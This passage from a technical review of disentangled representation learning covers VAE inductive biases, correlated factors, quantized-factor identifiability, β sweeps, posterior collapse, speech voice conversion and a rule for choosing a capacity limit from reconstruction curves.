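In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) altered dSprites and Shapes3D so that a VAE should tend to mix the factors in its code. They first trained a β-VAE from many random starting points and kept the most disentangled and most entangled models, as measured by MIG. Then they trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image so that the images would be easier to rebuild from the entangled code and harder to rebuild from the disentangled one. The pattern depended only on the image's true factors, and no pixel could change by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. Every altered image still corresponds to one combination of factor values, which a person can still read from the image.

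They then trained new models from scratch on the altered images. As a control, they trained others on images with random noise of the same strength. The table gives mean MIG over ten seeds:

| | dSprites | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
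| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the alteration cut the MIG of every VAE by more than half, and the β-VAE ended up close to a plain autoencoder (0.06). Random noise did no harm, so the pattern of the change matters, not its size. The dSprites results are less clear, because noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score considerably and hurt FactorVAE more than the pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the small variance of dSprites images, in which noise can hide a weak factor such as orientation.

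The methods in the last two rows learn from sequences of images. SlowVAE assumes that few factors change from one frame to the next, and this assumption provably identifies the factors. Its scores still fell after the alteration, which suggests that in practice it depended on the same local structure as the other VAEs. PCL (permutation contrastive learning) also uses changes over time but is not a variational model, and the alteration did not lower its scores.

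Retuning the VAEs did not solve the problem. Much stronger regularisation partly restored MIG on Shapes3D, but only once the models had fewer active latents than there were factors. The experiment is adversarial, though, because the researchers used labels to find a harmful pattern. They leave open how often natural images have local structure that agrees with the factors people care about.

### Overlap between images

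Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, looked for the helpful structure in the reconstruction loss. They measured the distance between two images as the loss from outputting one in place of the other, which for most models is the mean squared difference between pixels. As in Burgess and colleagues' argument about overlapping codes, training places images that are close by this measure next to each other in the code.

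In the standard benchmarks, this distance happens to correspond to the factors. Two dSprites images that differ only in vertical position are 0.058 apart on average. The average is 0.056 for horizontal position, 0.025 for scale, 0.021 for shape and 0.017 for orientation. The models of Burgess and colleagues began to encode the factors in this order as the permitted rate rose. Two images picked at random are 0.075 apart on average, further than two that differ in a single factor.

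Michlo and colleagues then built a data set, XYSquares, that lacks this structure. Each image contains a red, a green and a blue square, 8 pixels wide, and each square can occupy any cell of an 8 × 8 grid. The six factors have eight values each, which gives 262,144 images. Squares in different cells never overlap, so moving a square by one cell changes as many pixels as moving it across the picture. The distance along every factor is always 0.0104.

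A model can therefore learn from the pixel loss that there are three separate squares, but nothing about rows and columns. All 64 positions of a square are equally far apart under this loss, so any numbering of them serves it as well as horizontal and vertical position. A β-VAE and Ada-GVAE, a method that learns from pairs of images sharing some of their factors, scored far lower on XYSquares than on the usual benchmarks, even at their best settings.

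Two repairs worked. The first reduced the grid spacing from 8 pixels to 1 while keeping eight positions per factor, so that squares in neighbouring positions overlap. Scores rose as the spacing fell. The second kept the original images and added a reconstruction loss computed on copies blurred with a window 63 pixels wide. Blurred squares overlap more when they are closer together, so the added loss depends on the distance between them, and both methods recovered the factors much better. But choosing a blur requires knowing that position matters, which is a form of supervision.

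A diagonal posterior makes the model favor some set of axes, and the images determine which set. Distances between images cannot explain why the model favors any axes, since rotating a code leaves those distances unchanged. Rolínek and colleagues' β-VAE also lost most of its advantage on dSprites without a diagonal posterior. Michlo and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that disentanglement comes from the data and the reconstruction loss, and that the field's focus on the KL term is misplaced.

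### Correlated factors

The benchmarks also help because their factors are independent by construction. In people, however, foot length and height are correlated, and Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) examine this case in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. A model with separate, independent latents for foot length and height would generate many tall people with tiny feet, which the data do not contain. Träuble and colleagues prove that if the true factors are dependent and the prior is independent, a model can match the data distribution perfectly only if its latents are entangled. With such a prior, a disentangled code can therefore fit the data as well as entangled codes when the factors are independent, but fits worse than the best entangled codes when they are dependent.

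The total correlation of the factors measures the mismatch between the prior and a code with one latent per factor. For two normally distributed factors with a correlation of 0.9, this mismatch is 0.83 nats before any noise is added. If the factors have equal variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so a code that uses those instead has no mismatch once each has been rescaled. Raising β increases the disentangled code's disadvantage.

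To see what happens in practice, Träuble and colleagues took images from Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D so that the values of two factors mostly fell in a band around a diagonal line. The width σ of the band, as a share of the factors' range, set the strength of the correlation. They trained 2,880 VAEs of six kinds without labels, and scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the code (lower is better):

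| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 (strong) | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and camera orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the two arm positions | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

On Shapes3D, models trained on data with strongly correlated factors typically had one latent that changed size and orientation together, along the band, and another that moved across it. These latents correspond to the sum and difference in the worked case. The effect was small on dSprites and MPI3D, perhaps because the models separated those factors poorly to begin with. The usual scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal the problem.

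Simon and colleagues proved that factors with perpendicular effects are recoverable even when correlated, provided every combination of values occurs. Under the strongest correlation, some combinations of size and orientation had essentially zero probability, so these results do not contradict the theorem.

A little extra information can repair the damage. Träuble and colleagues picked out the two latents most useful for predicting the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from those latents to the factors on 100 labelled images, and replaced the latents with its predictions. The Shapes3D score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next. Using 10,000 labels helped hardly any further. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked better still and often gave a perfect D score, regardless of the correlation strength.

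### Scoring codes when factors are dependent

Dependence between factors also makes the standard scores unreliable, as in the earlier example of bananas that are usually yellow. Suppose shape and colour each take two values and agree 90% of the time. A latent that stores the shape exactly also carries 0.53 bits about colour. If a second latent stores the colour exactly, the code is as good as it can be, yet its InfoM is only 0.31.

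Almudévar and Ortega propose a definition that avoids this. A latent is *minimal* for a factor if it carries no information about the image beyond what the factor itself accounts for, and *sufficient* if it carries everything the image reveals about the factor. A disentangled code has a latent for each factor that is both. They measure the two properties with

minimality = I(latent; factor) ÷ I(latent; image)

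sufficiency = I(latent; factor) ÷ I(factor; image)

Each latent's minimality is its highest value over the factors, and each factor's sufficiency is its highest value over the latents. The overall scores average these values. In the shape and colour example, both scores are 1. A latent that recorded whether shape and colour agree would have a minimality of 0, because on its own it carries no information about either. Minimality also falls when a latent encodes irrelevant detail such as a shadow, which the older scores mostly do not reflect.

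Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three benchmarks and compared the scores with performance on tasks that a disentangled code should make easier. Sufficiency predicted how accurately a small classifier could read a factor from one latent. Its predictions remained reliable as the factors became more dependent, while those of the other scores got much worse. Minimality best predicted whether changing one factor alters only the matching latent.

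Their scores are designed to become more lenient as dependence between the factors grows. If foot length and height were almost perfectly correlated, a single latent for overall body size would do well on both, though this is the kind of mixing that Träuble and colleagues want to undo. Whether to accept the mixing depends on whether the code must still work when the correlation changes. The scores require labels and are not differentiable, so they can be used to evaluate a finished code but not to guide training.

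### What quantisation can identify

Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* that the data can determine which interval each continuous factor falls in, rather than its exact value, even if the factors are dependent. The result holds for any smooth invertible mixing with a smooth inverse, but it assumes that the density of the factors has sudden jumps parallel to the axes.

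Suppose size and hue each run from 0 to 1. The density of the data changes abruptly at size 0.5 and at hues 0.3 and 0.7, and is constant in between:

| Density | Hue below 0.3 | Hue 0.3 to 0.7 | Hue above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size below 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Size above 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The factors are dependent, since 55% of small objects have a low hue but only 17% of large ones do. Even so, the density jumps at size 0.5 whatever the hue, and at the same two hues whatever the size. These jumps form three lines that divide the square into six cells.

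The unknown mixing function bends the square into a curved sheet of images, and the lines become curves. It smoothly stretches some regions and squeezes others, which thins out or concentrates the data. Immediately on either side of a line, the density changes by the same factor, so a fourfold jump remains a fourfold jump. No smooth invertible map can erase a jump or create one. The learner can therefore find the curves in the data and look for a smooth invertible map that straightens them into lines parallel to the axes. The inverse of the mixing is one such map.

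Barin-Pacela and colleagues prove in three steps that any map that does this puts every point in the right cell, up to swapping or reversing the axes.

1. Each original line ends up as one whole line. A smooth map cannot turn a straight line into one with a corner, so the line cannot switch to another at a crossing.
2. Lines that belonged to the same factor still do. The size line crosses both hue lines, and it must go on crossing them after straightening, so both hue lines have to be perpendicular to it and hence share an axis.
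3. Lines along one axis keep their order, or reverse it, because a line that lies between two others still separates them.

Knowing which side of each line a point is on is therefore enough to know its cell. The full theorem requires a connected support and at least one jump along every factor. It also requires one line per factor, where these lines meet at a point and each crosses all the lines belonging to the other factors.

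The theorem is compatible with the negative result because Barin-Pacela and colleagues allow only smooth maps, and the map Locatello and colleagues use to build their mixed twin is not smooth. It passes each factor through its cumulative distribution function, which has a kink wherever the density jumps. Smooth mixing is still possible inside a cell, so the exact values of size and hue remain undetermined. In the example, the learner recovers at most 1 bit about size and 1.58 bits about hue.

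A finite sample gives only a smoothed estimate of the density, so a jump in the density looks like a steep slope in real data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that steep slopes should be common. For example, because of gravity, people are usually standing or lying down and seldom at 45°, whatever the background. They found a grid of steep slopes in NASA's archive of planets outside the solar system, using stellar magnitude and planet radius. Their own experiment covered only linear mixing, where their method recovered the axes for correlated factors on which standard linear independent component analysis failed.

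This theorem covers dividing factors at natural jumps in their density, but not rounding a latent to a chosen number of values. The designer chooses the number of values, ten in QLAE and twelve in Tripod, and nothing ties the boundaries between them to jumps in the data. The theorem also does not cover factors that are discrete to begin with, and it does not limit information, because the learned map is invertible and so keeps all of it.

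### Cliff

*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* turns the theorem into a training penalty for nonlinear mixing, called Cliff after the steep slopes it looks for. For each batch of images, the program estimates the density of every latent, and of every pair of latents, by summing small bell curves, as Tripod does. The penalty has three parts:

- **Steep slopes.** The density of each latent should be nearly flat except at a few places. The program treats the steepness of the density as a distribution in its own right and minimises its entropy, which is lowest when the steepness is concentrated at a few points. A jump that runs diagonally across two latents gets smeared out in the density of either one, so this part also favours alignment with the axes.
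- **Fixed locations.** The slopes of one latent should be in the same places whatever the value of another. The program compares the locations at several values of the second latent and penalises the differences.
- **No collapse.** Each latent should spread over its range. Without this part, a latent could satisfy the first one by squeezing all its values into a single spike.

The cleanest test used pictures of two coloured balls, whose four coordinates had jumps parallel to the axes. The score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between each true coordinate and its matching latent, out of 100. Over ten starting points, an autoencoder with the Cliff penalty scored 71.1, against 60.5 for IOSS, a penalty that requires the range of each latent not to depend on the others. The standard errors are 3.0 and 5.6, so Cliff's lead is less than twice its standard error.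 An MCC of 71 is well short of full recovery, even though the data were made to fit the theorem. On simpler two-dimensional data, Cliff scored 94.1 and IOSS 91.6.

On Shapes3D, a β-VAE with the Cliff penalty had a D score of 80.3 out of 100, compared with 69.7 for a β-VAE alone and 70.6 for a rival penalty based on the same idea as IOSS. The factors in Shapes3D take evenly spaced values, so any slopes the Cliff penalty found came partly from the smoothing. Cliff's settings were also tuned with the D score, which requires labels, and it had several more settings to tune than the β-VAE. In Baykal and colleagues' experiments, which used different networks, QLAE had a D score of 91 on the same data without such a penalty.

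## What happens when the limit is too tight or too loose

Each of the methods above has a setting that limits the information in the code: the weight β, a target rate C, or the number of values a latent can take. If the limit is too tight, the code leaves out the factors that matter least to reconstruction. If it is too loose, factors spread over several latents and mix. Sparse autoencoders, which limit how many latents can be active at once, have the same two problems when that number is too small or too large.

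### Lost factors and mixed factors

When Burgess and colleagues trained models on pictures of a blob, the model with β = 150 used only two latents for the blob's position, while the model with a looser limit, β = 1, used four. The β = 1 model's decoder often produced poor images, including some with two blobs, near points where a small change in a latent made the blob jump.

A tight limit removes factors. At 3.1 nats, for example, the decoder trained on the true dSprites factors reproduced only position. Which factors are lost also depends on the rest of the image. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) includes a version of dSprites in which the background is a random patch of Munch's *The Scream*. The models' reconstructions lost the shape of the sprite, presumably because the background changes far more pixels.

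The linear example with variances 16 and 4 suggests why the best limit is neither too tight nor too loose. Rotating the latents by 45° mixes the two components and raises the loss by ½β ln(10² ÷ (16 × 4)), or about 0.22β. The penalty for mixing them therefore triples when β goes from 1 to 3. At β = 4 the smaller component drops out, leaving only one component in the code.

The two failures affect InfoM and MIG differently. If a code stores two of five factors perfectly, in one latent each, and drops the other three, its InfoM is 1, because InfoM excludes latents that never change, but its MIG is only 0.4. If the code stores all five factors but keeps two identical copies of each, InfoM is still 1 and MIG is 0. InfoM falls only when a latent mixes factors, as happened when Hsu and colleagues gave each latent of *Tripod* 144 values instead of 12.

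A limit can also be too loose for some factors and too tight for others. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, added a reward for high entropy in each latent to make it carry more information. On dSprites, one latent tended to encode both shape and scale, while a position could spread over more than one latent. Shape has 1.6 bits of entropy and scale has 2.6, but their 18 combinations have 4.2, so storing both gives a latent a higher reward. Shi's model still scored 0.891 on Kim and Mnih's measure, against 0.847 for the best β-VAE, but these figures come from the best of ten seeds.

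### A sweep of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues measured how much the strength of the limit matters by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths per method, seven datasets and 50 seeds. The methods were the β-VAE, the rising target C, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between latents. All the models used the same networks and ten latents, and training them took about two and a half years of GPU time.

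A simple regression that predicted a model's disentanglement score from its method alone explained 37% of the variance, averaged over datasets. Adding the regularization strength raised this to 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. These shares depend on the six strengths chosen for each method, and a wider range would probably have made strength look more important. The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. On Cars3D, a set of car pictures, a model with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

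Locatello and colleagues found no regularization strength that worked well across datasets, so there was no rule of thumb for choosing one. They also checked whether any measure that doesn't need labels could identify the good models. They tried the reconstruction error, the KL term, the sum of the two and the total correlation, but none tracked the disentanglement scores reliably.

A remaining option is to tune on a dataset with labels and reuse the settings elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues picked the best setting according to one score on one dataset, and compared a model trained with it to a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the tuned model did at least as well:

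| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Tuning on another dataset hardly helps, because a randomly picked setting would do at least as well about half the time. Settings transferred well only between dSprites and its coloured version. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the extended version of the study, added an eighth dataset and reported nearly the same figures. Even with a well-chosen setting, nobody can tell a good random seed from a bad one without labels.

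The sweep also showed that a tighter limit can make latents look more independent than they are. As β rose, the total correlation of the noisy codes fell, but the total correlation of the means, which researchers normally use as the code, rose. This can happen because noise hides dependence between the means. Suppose two latents have means with a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and each adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9. The noisy codes have a correlation of only 0.09 and a total correlation of 0.004 nats, compared with 0.83 nats for the means.

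### Later replications

Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, tried to reproduce the best-known result for the β-VAE, a score of 99% on dSprites. The score comes from a test in which pairs of images share the value of one factor. A classifier sees how much each latent differs between the two images and guesses which factor they share. Fil and colleagues used four seeds:

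| | All five factors | Without shape | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 65% | 82% | – |
| β = 1 | 64% | 82% | 62% |
| β = 4 | 75% | 89% | 99% |
| β = 10 | 77% | 87% | – |
| PCA | 70% | 89% | 85% |

Fil and colleagues came closest to the original result when they left out shape and ignored the worst runs, two choices that Higgins and colleagues had described only in an appendix. Higgins and colleagues had discarded the worst half of their runs. Without such a filter, the β-VAE with β = 4 had a standard deviation of about 15 points and did no better than PCA on four factors. A convolutional network did much better, often scoring close to 100% on four factors and around 90% on five. But when Fil and colleagues changed one latent at a time and looked at the decoded images, generally only two of the five factors had a good latent of their own, so the test is too lenient to show whether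 a model has separated the factors.

Experiments by Fil and colleagues also contradict the idea that β should be above 1. On a rendered version of MPI3D, β = 0.1 scored best, followed by β = 1. The researchers suggest that the harder images change the balance between the reconstruction loss and the KL term. The linear example points to a more specific reason. The objects in MPI3D are small, so their factors change few pixels, and a β of 4 or 10 may keep those factors out of the code. With only three seeds on this dataset, the ranking of β = 0.1 and β = 1 is uncertain.

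The effect of the seed depends on the dataset. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), DCI scores on Shapes3D varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.09 for every method. On dSprites, they varied much more for the β-VAE and one version of DIP-VAE.

### Scores that peak at intermediate β

Vu and colleagues varied β more systematically, training β-VAEs on dSprites, Shapes3D and the real photographs of MPI3D with eight values of β from 1 to 256 and ten seeds per setting. They measured MIG and a similar score, SAP, which compares how well the best and second-best latents predict each factor. Both scores peaked at intermediate β on every dataset, and they fell most sharply beyond the peak on MPI3D.

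Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, had already argued that the best β must be finite, because the model imposes two conflicting constraints. The prior pushes the latents to be independent across the whole dataset, while the diagonal posterior makes them independent for any single image. Suppose a picture shows only the combined brightness of two independent lamps. For a given total, a brighter first lamp means a dimmer second one. A diagonal posterior cannot represent this link, and raising β strengthens the conflict.

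Vu and colleagues argue that MIG and SAP scores fall at high β because the code loses information about the factors, not because its latents mix them. Both metrics measure gaps between latents in how informative they are about a factor, so a code with no information about the factors scores zero on both, even if its latents are independent.

### Why a linear model can collapse at any β above 1

Vu and colleagues prove that this loss can be total in a linear model. Normally distributed factors produce the data through a linear mixture plus noise, and the encoder and decoder are linear. The decoder can learn its own output noise, including how the noise is correlated across outputs. For any β above 1, alternately updating the encoder and decoder then drives the information in the code to zero.

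With one data variable x and one latent z, the encoder computes z = bx plus noise of variance w, and the decoder outputs az plus noise of variance u.

- For a given encoder, the best decoder satisfies a/u = b/w.
- For a given decoder, the best encoder satisfies b/w = a/(βu).

Each round of updates divides b/w by β, so at β = 2, ten rounds make it 1,024 times smaller. Training can settle only where the updates change nothing, and zero is the only number that halving leaves unchanged. Training therefore settles at b = 0, where the latent ignores the data. At β = 1 the ratio never changes, so every amount of information is equally good. When β is below 1, the ratio grows every round, and the code copies the data more and more exactly.

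The general proof applies the same step to matrices. Vu and colleagues checked the result on simulated data with 100 measured variables, ten latents and five factors, using 50 random starting points per setting. Both the alternating updates and an ordinary training algorithm led to collapse when β was above 1.

### What a nat buys

The theorem depends on the decoder's freedom to learn its noise. If a latent spends R nats on a variable with variance v, the remaining squared error is v × e^(−2R). With learned noise, the distortion is half the logarithm of this error plus a constant, so every nat of rate lowers it by one nat, as on the straight line that Alemi and colleagues found for perfectly flexible networks. The loss is then

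constant + (β − 1) × R

and for any β above 1 the minimum is at R = 0.

When the noise variance is fixed at 1, the distortion is half the squared error itself, and the early nats are worth much more than the later ones. For a variable with variance 16, the distortion falls by:

| | Learned noise | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| First nat | 1 | 6.92 |
| Second nat | 1 | 0.94 |
| Third nat | 1 | 0.13 |

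With fixed noise, the model adds information until the next small amount would improve reconstruction by less than β per unit of information, so raising β removes information gradually. According to *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), total collapse requires β times the noise variance to exceed the largest variance in the data. In a test with convolutional networks, the KL term reached zero at a β of about 22, rather than just above 1.

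A common intermediate choice is for the decoder to learn a single noise variance shared by all its outputs. In the example with variances 16 and 4, the distortion then initially falls by 2 × 16 ÷ 20 = 1.6 nats for each nat of information about the larger component, where 2 is the number of outputs and 20 is their total variance. The code therefore keeps some information until β reaches 1.6. In an image with 4,096 pixels, the code would keep some information about a direction that accounts for a tenth of the total variance until β reached about 410.

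The theorem does not directly explain the results on images, because the decoders in Vu and colleagues' image experiments output a probability for each pixel and have no noise variance to learn. Scores in these experiments also declined more gradually than in the linear simulations. The lost-information explanation is still consistent with this decline, since reconstruction got worse as the scores fell. A β-VAE with fully learned decoder noise should be much more fragile than most published β-VAEs.

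### A penalty that keeps information in the code

Vu and colleagues' remedy, the λβ-VAE, adds a second reconstruction term:

loss = distortion + β × KL + λ × squared error

The learned noise cannot weaken this new term. It acts like a second decoder whose noise variance is fixed at 1/(2λ). In the linear case, a small amount of extra information now lowers the loss by 1 + 2λe per nat, where e is the remaining squared error, and the model keeps adding information until this equals β. The error that remains is

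e = (β − 1) ÷ (2λ)

For a variable with variance 16 and β = 5, the original model collapses. With λ = 1, the error falls to 2, the latent carries 1.04 nats, and the model would collapse only if β were above 33.

On images, Vu and colleagues first trained ordinary β-VAEs for 150,000 steps, so that the new penalty could not interfere while the latents were separating. They then added the penalty, with λ between 4 and 32, and trained for another 50,000 steps. At high β, the extra training lowered the reconstruction error and kept MIG and SAP from collapsing, which widened the range of β that gave usable codes.

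The paper describes λ as a separate control that protects information while β handles separation. In the linear formula, however, the two settings affect the remaining error only through the ratio (β − 1)/λ, so doubling λ has the same effect on the error as halving β − 1. This suggests the method is less new than that description implies. The experiment doesn't include an obvious comparison, a β-VAE whose β drops for the last 50,000 steps. DynamicVAE, whose β falls during training, had also kept its separation while reconstruction improved.

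The λβ-VAE also has two settings to choose instead of one. Vu and colleagues choose them by weighing reconstruction error against MIG, which requires labels. They acknowledge that keeping information in the code does not make the factors identifiable, since an informative code can still mix them.

### Speech: leaking voices and lost content

Voice conversion, which makes a recording sound as if someone else had spoken it, involves the same trade-off. A typical system compresses the recording into a code and gives the decoder a separate description of the new voice. The code should keep what the speaker said and how they said it, but not their timbre, the characteristic sound of their voice. If the code is too wide, the original timbre leaks through. According to *USM-VC* (2025), some systems narrow the code and others quantise it to limit this leakage, but it is often unavoidable.

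*ProsoCodec* (2026) measures the trade-off in bits per second. Its code carries the rhythm and melody of speech, because the decoder already has the text. Higher bitrates reconstructed the original recording better but let through more of the original timbre, which made conversion to a new voice worse. The chosen compromise was 150 bits per second, from 12.5 codes per second at 12 bits each (a codebook of 4,096 entries). With no code, the output matched the new voice well, but its melody no longer followed the original.

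*LinearVC* (2025) limits the number of dimensions a linear method uses to represent the content of speech. With 16 dimensions, a speech recogniser got fewer than 4% of characters wrong, and the error rate was lowest at 24. Similarity to the new speaker improved up to 200 dimensions and then fell, probably because the original voice was leaking in. The final system used 100, so the best setting for the whole task was higher than the best for the words alone.

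Quantising can reduce leakage too. *TVTSyn* (2026) compares several versions of a speech code by plotting recordings as points on a map. Without a bottleneck, recordings by the same speaker formed tight clusters. The clusters were much looser when the code was either narrow or quantised. But this evidence is visual, and a code with loose clusters may still contain the speaker's identity.

The speech problem is easier than recovering the factors of an image without labels, because the designers know which factor they want to remove, give it to the decoder separately, and can measure both failures directly. They can therefore tune the width of the code to the task, which they could not do with unlabelled images.

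### Tables: collapse at a modest β

In tables of records, even a moderate β can remove nearly everything. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, trained five kinds of VAE on four tables and on dSprites, with three seeds each. They measured the reconstruction error and the effect of a latent, meaning the average change in the output when that latent moves through its usual range. The table compares an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE at β = 4:

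| | Error, VAE | Error, β-VAE | Effect, VAE | Effect, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income records) | 0.477 | 0.951 | 0.078 | 0.0003 |
| Credit default | 0.246 | 0.523 | 0.160 | 0.087 |
| Bank marketing | 0.297 | 0.791 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Wine quality | 0.361 | 0.867 | 0.173 | 0.056 |
| dSprites | 0.246 | 0.260 | 0.168 | 0.133 |

On the tabular datasets, the β-VAE's reconstruction error was 2.0 to 2.7 times the VAE's, compared with 1.06 times on dSprites. On the Adult data, moving a latent hardly changed the output. On the wine data, the β-VAE's error was 0.867, not much better than the error of about 1 from always guessing the average, since the measurements were scaled to a variance of 1.

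Roy and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one another, while the columns of a table each carry different information, so the same β is a tighter limit on a table. The variance thresholds of the linear example lead to the same conclusion. The wine data has 11 columns, so its total variance is 11. With β = 4 and a fixed noise variance of 1, at most two directions can have enough variance to be encoded. In images, the variance of a factor adds up over many pixels.

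The β-VAE also had the highest modularity of the five models on the tables (0.132, against 0.087 for the VAE), although its MIG was much lower (0.051 against 0.146). Roy and colleagues attribute this to the few latents that remained active, each responding to a narrow group of columns. The differences in modularity are small compared with the variation between runs, but this pattern is expected when a code drops factors without mixing them.

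The study tested only one value of β, so it cannot show whether the collapse on tables is gradual or sudden. Its only image dataset was dSprites, so it also cannot show how far dSprites represents images in general. Tables may need a much looser limit. The KL weights of 0.03 and 0.05 that Lang and colleagues used on one of their tables also suggest this.

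## Choosing the limit from the reconstruction curve

The limit must be chosen separately for each dataset, usually without labels, because a limit that suits one dataset can leave the code with no information on another. Reconstruction error needs no labels, and it falls as the code gets more capacity. In the *Tripod* paper, Hsu and colleagues suggest starting with too little capacity and raising it until reconstruction stops improving much. They call this a potential procedure and did not test it.

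Locatello and colleagues' sweep is a reason for caution, because reconstruction error did not track disentanglement scores in their models. But they used reconstruction error to rank finished models, whereas the saturation rule uses only the shape of the reconstruction curve.

### The rule as an algorithm

For a quantised code, the rule could run as follows.

1. Fix the number of latents, for example at twice the number of factors one expects, and list the numbers of values per latent to try, such as 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16.
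2. Starting with the smallest, train k models from different seeds at each setting. Record the mean reconstruction error on held-out images and its standard deviation s across the seeds.
3. Compute the gain from each increase, which is the drop in mean error, and its standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²) ÷ k).
4. Stop when two increases in a row each bring a gain of less than two standard errors, and keep the setting before them.

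For a VAE, the list holds target rates C instead, perhaps 2 nats apart. Training holds each target until the error levels off, then raises C. One training run per seed can cover the whole list, because the objective of Burgess and colleagues already raises the target during training. Hsu and colleagues note that a quantised code could also change its number of values during training if the allowed values are fixed rather than learned, as in *Tripod*.

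Suppose four increasing capacity limits give reconstruction errors of 40, 22, 15.0 and 14.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across three seeds. The last gain is 0.4 and its standard error is 0.41, so the stopping test rejects it. With 30 seeds the standard error drops to 0.13, and the test accepts the same gain. Training more models therefore leads to a larger selected capacity, unless the test also requires a minimum worthwhile gain.

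Setting a minimum reduction in distortion per extra nat of information is the same as choosing β. For example, a rule that stops when another nat reduces distortion by less than 4 nats selects the same point as a β-VAE with β = 4.

Another option is to set an absolute threshold on reconstruction error. Before scoring their models, Hsu and colleagues discarded checkpoints with visible reconstruction errors. Their threshold ranged from 34 decibels on Falcor3D to 42 on MPI3D, which corresponds to a typical pixel error between 2% and 0.8% of the full range. Tripod met these thresholds with 12 values per latent, so a rule that increased the number of values until the errors were invisible would have stopped at 12 or fewer. That is at least below 144, the setting that made the latents mix factors.

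### The assumption behind it

Hsu and colleagues say the key assumption is that the true factors are an optimal or near-optimal compression of the data. If so, the reconstruction error should fall as the limit rises until the code can hold all the factors, and then level off. But the point where it levels off only determines the length of the code, and a code that mixes the factors or gives each example a serial number has the same length.

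On Shapes3D, reconstruction can level off at a code length too short to keep the six factors in separate latents. Twelve latents with three values each allow 531,441 codes, enough for all 480,000 images, so a network that could use any code would stop improving there. Keeping the factors separate with three values per latent takes 16 latents: three for each of the four factors with 10 or 15 values, and two each for scale and shape. With four values per latent, 11 latents are enough. Real networks have difficulty using codes that mix the factors, so they would probably level off later than three values, but how much later is an open question.

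### The dSprites numbers

In a VAE, even the length is hard to determine from the reconstruction curve. The table compares the running total of the factors' entropies with the rates at which Burgess and colleagues' decoder, trained on the true factors, reproduced each factor.

| | Entropy (nats) | Running total | Rate when reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
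| Scale | 1.8 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Shape | 1.1 | 9.8 | 15.4 |
| Orientation | 3.7 | 13.5 | 23.8 |

At 3.1 nats the code holds less than half the information needed to specify position exactly. Each axis gets about 1.5 nats, enough to distinguish four or five positions out of 32, and the images were blurry. At 15.4 nats the rate exceeds the 13.5-nat entropy of all five factors combined, but the decoder still could not reproduce orientation. Setting C to 13.5 to match that entropy would therefore give a model that leaves out orientation.

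The excess does not come from noisy latents being unable to hold discrete factors cheaply. Suppose a factor has n evenly spaced values and the noise in its latent has a standard deviation of a quarter of the gap between them. The decoder can then pick the right value about 95% of the time, and the rate is

½ ln(1 + 4(n² − 1)/3)

This comes to 3.6 nats for each position, 1.9 for scale, 1.2 for shape and 3.8 for orientation, or 14.2 in total. The other 9.6 nats went to extra precision. Spread evenly over the five latents, they would make the noise about seven times smaller. Some of that precision is useful, since 3.5 nats are enough to halve the noise, which cuts the misreadings from 5% to less than 0.01%. Much of the rest is probably there because the objective makes the model use every nat that C allows.

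On dSprites, the rate at saturation is about 24 nats. This is well above both the entropy of the factors and the targets that gave the best separation, 5 nats for Wu and colleagues and 16 for ControlVAE. Exceeding those targets may do little harm if the limit loosens slowly, because DynamicVAE kept its separation while its reconstructions improved.

### Texture, faint factors and shares

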